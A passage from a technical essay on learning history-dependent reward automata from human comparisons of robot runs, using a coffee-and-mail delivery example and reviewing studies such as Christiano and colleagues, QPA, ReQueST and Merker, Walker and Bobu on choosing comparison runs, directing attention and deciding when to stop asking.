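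A reward difference of 1 between two rollouts corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the better one, and a difference of 2 to an 88% chance. If someone always prefers the delivery with mail, their choices show only that it is worth more, not how much more. People may also make more mistakes when a difference is harder to see. The penalty inferred for a broken plant at the edge of the picture would then be too small.

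Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the rewards, because adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the difference between two clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues normalize the predicted rewards to a mean of zero. The level matters for a delivery robot, because a person comparing two equally bad runs has no way to report that both are bad.

### Which run the hypothesis has misjudged

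L\* and REMAP need a single sequence with its correct value, and learning that a hypothesis ranks two runs wrongly doesn't provide one. Suppose hypothesis A, which ignores the plant, values c p o at 1 and o at 0, and the person calls them equal. A must be wrong, but both runs could be worth 0, 1 or 2, so the error could be in either value or both.

The learner can infer slightly more when the person completely reverses A's ranking. Suppose A assigns 2 to c m p o and 1 to c o, and the person prefers c o. If the learner knows that 2 is the highest possible value, c m p o cannot be worth 2, because c o is worth more. Without that knowledge, A could be right about c m p o and wrong about c o, which might be worth 3.

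The learner can find the value of a disputed run by asking the person to compare it with a sequence whose value is known. Suppose the possible values are 0, 1 and 2, and the learner knows that c o has value 1. The disputed run then has value 2 if the person calls it better than c o, 1 if equal and 0 if worse. Each run needs only one comparison, so a pair needs at most two. In the example, the person ranks c p o below c o, so c p o has value 0. The person has already called o equal to c p o, so the learner knows that o also has value 0 without asking again.

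With more value classes, the learner first has the person compare the run with a reference sequence from the middle of the range, and each comparison halves the range that remains. If the learner has a reference for every class, m comparisons can place a run among 2^(m+1) − 1 classes, so seven classes take two comparisons and fifteen take three.

The result is a counterexample with its correct value, which is the strong feedback that REMAP requires. The person doesn't have to score the disputed run, but someone must already have told the learner the values of the reference runs. A demonstrator could do this by performing one run of each kind at the start.

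### Why the agent's own runs are not enough

Hypothesis B leaves out the mail. If the mail room is off the route, every rollout of the agent trained on B is a plain coffee delivery. B predicts a tie for every pair of rollouts and the person agrees, so even a thousand comparisons would not reveal that the robot should have brought the mail.

Hypothesis A does no worse in this test, which is surprising given the earlier results. Suppose the plant stands on the shortest route, so that all of A's rollouts are c m p o. If the environment gave the true reward, the first rollout would reveal the error, as Theorem 5.1 of Rens and colleagues implies. But when a person compares two such rollouts, A values both at 2 and the person values both at 0. The person may strongly dislike both runs, but the answer "equal" still confirms the hypothesis. Scoring rollouts tends to reveal errors where a hypothesis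 overvalues a run, but comparing rollouts with each other loses even this advantage.

Some variation in the agent's behaviour would help. If it occasionally walked round the plant, the person would prefer that run, contradicting the tie that A predicts. But a well-trained agent varies little in anything its hypothesis rewards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes a similar problem in its training data. Traces from a policy that exploits a reward machine concentrate on near-optimal paths and may never show failures or alternative routes. To address this, the paper generates extra examples from the current machine by listing the paths to its accepting and rejecting states and all their subsequences. This stops the learner from forgetting rare cases that the machine already represents. It would not help with B, because none of B's transitions involve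 the mail.

The person therefore needs to see at least one run from somewhere else. The table shows what happens with different comparison runs when the plant is on the route and the mail room is off it.

| Comparison run | Next to A's run, c m p o | Next to B's run, c o |
|---|---|---|
| Another run by the same agent | A predicts a tie, person agrees | B predicts a tie, person agrees |
| A robot standing still | A predicts a win, person sees a tie | B predicts a win, person agrees |
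| A demonstration, c m o | A predicts a tie, person prefers the demonstration | B predicts a tie, person prefers the demonstration |
| An agent trained on a suitable rival automaton, c m o | A predicts a tie, person prefers the rival's run | B predicts a tie, person prefers the rival's run |

The robot that stands still is worth including in any such test, because it costs nothing and restores the missing zero point. If a run is no better than doing nothing, it shouldn't earn a reward. (The person may even call A's run worse than doing nothing, in which case the target needs a negative value for a broken plant.)

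### Where the comparison run should come from

Random exploration is the easiest source of comparison attempts to arrange. In the corridor where the mail room lies beyond the coffee machine, a robot that moves left or right at random and resets on 1% of its steps brings both items in about one attempt in 21. Shown one of these attempts next to B's plain coffee delivery, the person would prefer the attempt that brings both. More frequent resets make such attempts far rarer. Most random attempts achieve nothing, so comparing the agent's run with them mainly tests whether it is better than nothing.

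Runs from earlier policies are already stored and at least look purposeful. An agent that had not finished training, or that followed a hypothesis the learner has since rejected, may have picked up the mail by accident, but this depends on luck.

Demonstrations are much more reliable for B, because a person who wants the mail will bring it. They are also the only source here that can contain an idea the learner hasn't considered. But people can't demonstrate every task. Christiano and colleagues developed their method partly for robots with many joints and non-human bodies, where a person can recognise good behaviour but not produce it. Even a good demonstrator may walk round the plant without thinking about it, and the learner wouldn't find out that this mattered unless the agent broke the plant in its own run.

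The most systematic option is to train another agent on a rival automaton, one that fits all the person's earlier answers but differs from the hypothesis. Let H be the hypothesis and R the rival, and let τ_H and τ_R be runs by agents trained on each. In a building without chance events, with the same start and time limit for both, each agent's run is the best possible under its own automaton:

H(τ_H) ≥ H(τ_R) and R(τ_R) ≥ R(τ_H).

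If either inequality is strict, the two automata predict different orders. Each automaton is compatible with only one of the person's three possible answers, so any answer rules out at least one automaton. If both inequalities are equalities, each run is optimal under both automata, and this robot would lose nothing by using the wrong automaton for this task.

In a closely related case, the best policies for two reward machines choose the same actions after every history of environment states. Shehab and colleagues call such machines policy-equivalent in that environment. A and the target can be policy-equivalent if the plant is far from any sensible route. Rollouts of their best policies then look the same, so comparing those rollouts can't distinguish the two machines. A learner should check for this before it asks a person to compare rollouts.

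The rival method also works on the five-state hypothesis that L\* proposed in the earlier run. That hypothesis ignores mail picked up before the coffee, so in the corridor that passes the mail room first, its agent produces m c m o. The agent for a rival that accepts the two items in either order goes straight from the coffee to the office, producing m c o. The hypothesis assigns these runs values of 2 and 1, respectively. A person who sees both items arrive in both runs will call them equal or prefer the quicker one, and either answer refutes the hypothesis.

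The hard part is finding the right rival. Roy and Huang's learner searches for rivals among logical formulas, and the person can guide the search with hints. In their example, a robot has to pick up an object and then deliver it. The learner asks whether something required is missing, and the person replies that a delivery should follow a pickup. The learner then searches first among formulas that include this rule. It asks about single runs, but the same search could supply pairs of runs to compare.

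For deliveries, a simple plan would be to build one rival for each label that isn't already part of the task. Each rival would change the value of a delivery if its label's event happened on the way. Its agent would make the event happen, and the person would compare the result with an ordinary coffee delivery. There are 32 labels and the task already uses c and o, so this would take 30 comparisons, or 15 minutes at thirty seconds each. It would expose the errors of both A and B. Testing every pair of events would take another 435 comparisons, about 3.6 hours, and would still not reveal that a teacher counts the mail only after three letters. As with a fixed list of candidates, the person could not correct an error that the hypothesis and all its rivals share.

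Training so many agents takes a lot of compute, but *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) does something similar for a racing game. A language model writes several reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each. A model that can interpret video then compares every pair of agents, and a statistical ranking picks the best one. The person gives feedback only on the winner. Showing the person the comparisons would be better for catching errors. If all the reward functions omit something, the model that judges the agents may overlook it too, and a person who sees only the winning run has nothing to compare it with.

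### What experiments with other reward functions show

Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons should continue while the agent trains. Their agent trains on a reward predicted by a neural network, which learns from people's comparisons of clips of the agent's behaviour. In one variant, the system collected all comparisons at the start of training. A program answered them using the true reward, with 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. This variant performed poorly. As the agent improved, it met situations that the early clips had not covered. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

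The Pong agent's error resembles B's, since its reward predictor had missed a way to do better. Collecting comparisons throughout training probably helps because an agent that is still learning varies its play, and a few clips show it scoring. A fully trained agent with hypothesis B no longer varies its play in this way, so a designer would have to show runs from throughout training to get the same benefit.

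People compared the clips in the main experiments. In the simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human answers were, in most cases, between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. People took three to five seconds per pair, but the clips lasted only one or two seconds. A clip that short could show a robot entering the office without showing whether it had broken the plant. For a reward that depends on history, people have to watch whole runs. Christiano and colleagues found that judging time grows roughly linearly with clip length once clips are long enough to understand.

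Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the queries should stray from the agent's current behaviour. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for staying close. Standard methods pick pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, but these pairs often show behaviour the agent has abandoned. Hu and colleagues instead took pairs at random from the agent's most recent runs. This change alone clearly improved learning on three simulated walking and running tasks.

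The complete method, QPA, also trains the agent more on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into extra training examples. The table compares QPA's average final score over five runs with that of PEBBLE, the standard method it builds on. A program supplied all the answers.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
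| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |

When Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the pairs from the agent's whole history instead, performance fell. This is weaker evidence against showing people random or old runs than it first seems, because their tasks reward every small gain in speed or posture. Two recent runs therefore usually differ in value, and the person's answer steers the agent towards an improvement. B's recent runs are all worth exactly 1, so comparing them would not steer the agent towards the mail.

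The theoretical argument for QPA has the same gap. If the reward model is wrong by at most ε on average over what the policy does, and the agent's own estimate of its future reward is off by at most α, then its estimate of the true future reward is off by at most

ε/(1 − γ) + α,

where γ is the discount factor. B is exactly right about everything its agent does, so ε is 0, and a trained agent can make α as small as it likes. The bound then guarantees that the agent correctly expects a reward of 1, and says nothing about the 2 it could have earned.

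*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) instead introduces ReQueST, a method that learns how the environment works and then invents behaviour for a user to judge. Some of the invented runs maximise the predicted reward, which helps to find behaviour that the reward model overvalues. Others minimise the predicted reward, are unlike anything the user has seen, or make several copies of the reward model disagree. Choosing runs that cause disagreement is the nearest equivalent to using a rival automaton.

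In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. The usual method, which collected feedback on rollouts of an agent trained on the current reward model, never learned about the trap, and its agents entered it in 75% of test runs. But when testing started from the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the usual method and sometimes did worse.

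This fits with what Hu and colleagues found, because their agents also stayed in one environment. Rollouts are an efficient source of questions for a robot that will keep doing the same job in the same place, provided its runs differ enough in value to compare. If the robot will move to another building, the person also needs to be asked about behaviour that it has no reason to show in the current one. The users in Reddy and colleagues' experiments were programs that labelled single steps as good, unsafe or neutral, so the results are little evidence of how people would cope with invented runs. ReQueST can produce runs that are hard to interpret, and in a car-racing game it worked best when restricted to behaviour that was possible under its model of the game.

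### Telling people what to look at

A well-chosen pair doesn't help if the person misses the difference between the rollouts. A formative study with 12 participants for *FARPLS* (2024), a tool for comparing robot videos, suggested that people may overlook less obvious features of a task and form biased criteria as a result. Comparing many pairs may also tire them and make their answers worse.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested a remedy with a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the laptop. The robot uses earlier demonstrations to work out which features the teacher has covered well, which they have neglected and which don't matter. It then discards what it had inferred about the neglected features, so that its questions focus on them. It can also ask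 the teacher to pay attention to a particular feature, such as the distance to the laptop.

Twelve people tried all four conditions, which varied whether they got the targeted questions and whether they got the explanation. In each condition they compared ten pairs for each of two tasks. The simulated demonstrations had neglected the laptop in one task and the person in the other. Merker and colleagues measured the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest.

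| Factor | Effect on the learned reward | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions | Better: F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001 | None: p = 0.985 |
| Explanation | Better: F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001 | Lower: p = 0.002 |

The two factors also strengthened each other (p = 0.002). With an explanation, people found the questions easier, understood the purpose of the questions better, and reported a lower workload (about 17 points out of 100, down from 25). They didn't significantly prefer the explanations, though. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the feature compared with everything else.

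This is the best available evidence that a program can improve people's comparisons by directing their attention. The study was small, and its conditions favored the method because participants knew all four objectives in advance and the robot had the correct list of neglected features. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. When the robot had to infer the neglected features, targeted questions improved the result by an average of 13% after five questions and by 30.8% in the best case.

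A learner with two rival automata could easily produce such explanations. It can run both automata on the two rollouts, find the event that makes their values differ, and tell the person that one robot picked up the mail and the other did not. This would also help a person who had never thought about the mail. It works only if the event has a label and at least one of the automata responds to it.

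Safety filters can hide a hypothesis's mistakes from the person comparing rollouts. Merker and colleagues showed their trajectories in simulation because a real robot would need a filter to run arbitrary ones safely, and people would then see only acceptable behaviour. They cite Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, who argue that reward models calibrated on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. If a filter always steers the delivery robot round the plant, no pair will show hypothesis A's mistake, and people will discover it only when somebody uses A without the filter.

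### When to stop asking

The arithmetic for random sequences also applies here. If the answers on 60 independent pairs all match, we can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is at most about 5%, because 0.95⁶⁰ is 4.6%. Comparing 60 pairs takes half an hour at thirty seconds per pair.

The bound applies only to pairs from the same source, with the same policy. The disagreement rate for pairs of B's own rollouts is exactly zero, so 60 matching answers on those pairs don't bound the rate for pairs from other sources. After each change to the hypothesis, the program has to train a new agent and restart the count. For 95% confidence overall across up to three rounds, each round needs 80 pairs instead of 60.

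The pairs also have to be independent. Twelve rollouts can form 66 pairs, but if the robot breaks the plant in 5% of its rollouts, there is a 54% chance that none of the twelve shows it. Sixty pairs that share no rollouts contain 120 rollouts, which lowers that chance to 0.2%. In an expert evaluation for *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an interface that shows many rollouts at once collected 86.7% more preferences than one that shows pairs. Many of these preferences may involve the same few rollouts, in which case they can't all count towards the 60.

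Random mistakes make it hard for the learner to stop. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. If half of those answers are wrong, a person contradicts a perfect hypothesis on 5% of pairs, and the hypothesis has only a 4.6% chance of passing 60 comparisons. The learner can instead repeat any pair on which the person disagrees with the hypothesis, and reject the hypothesis only if the person disagrees all three times. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting a correct hypothesis then falls below 1%, and only about three of the 60 pairs need repeating.

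Repeating disputed pairs doesn't help when the person overlooks a difference, because this usually looks like agreement. Suppose the program compares B's deliveries with random attempts in the corridor, where one attempt in 21 brings both items. B would pass 60 comparisons about 5% of the time if the person always notices the mail, and about 24% of the time if they miss it half the time. If the camera never shows what the robot is carrying, every answer will match B's prediction, and learning will end with the robot still leaving the mail in the mail room.
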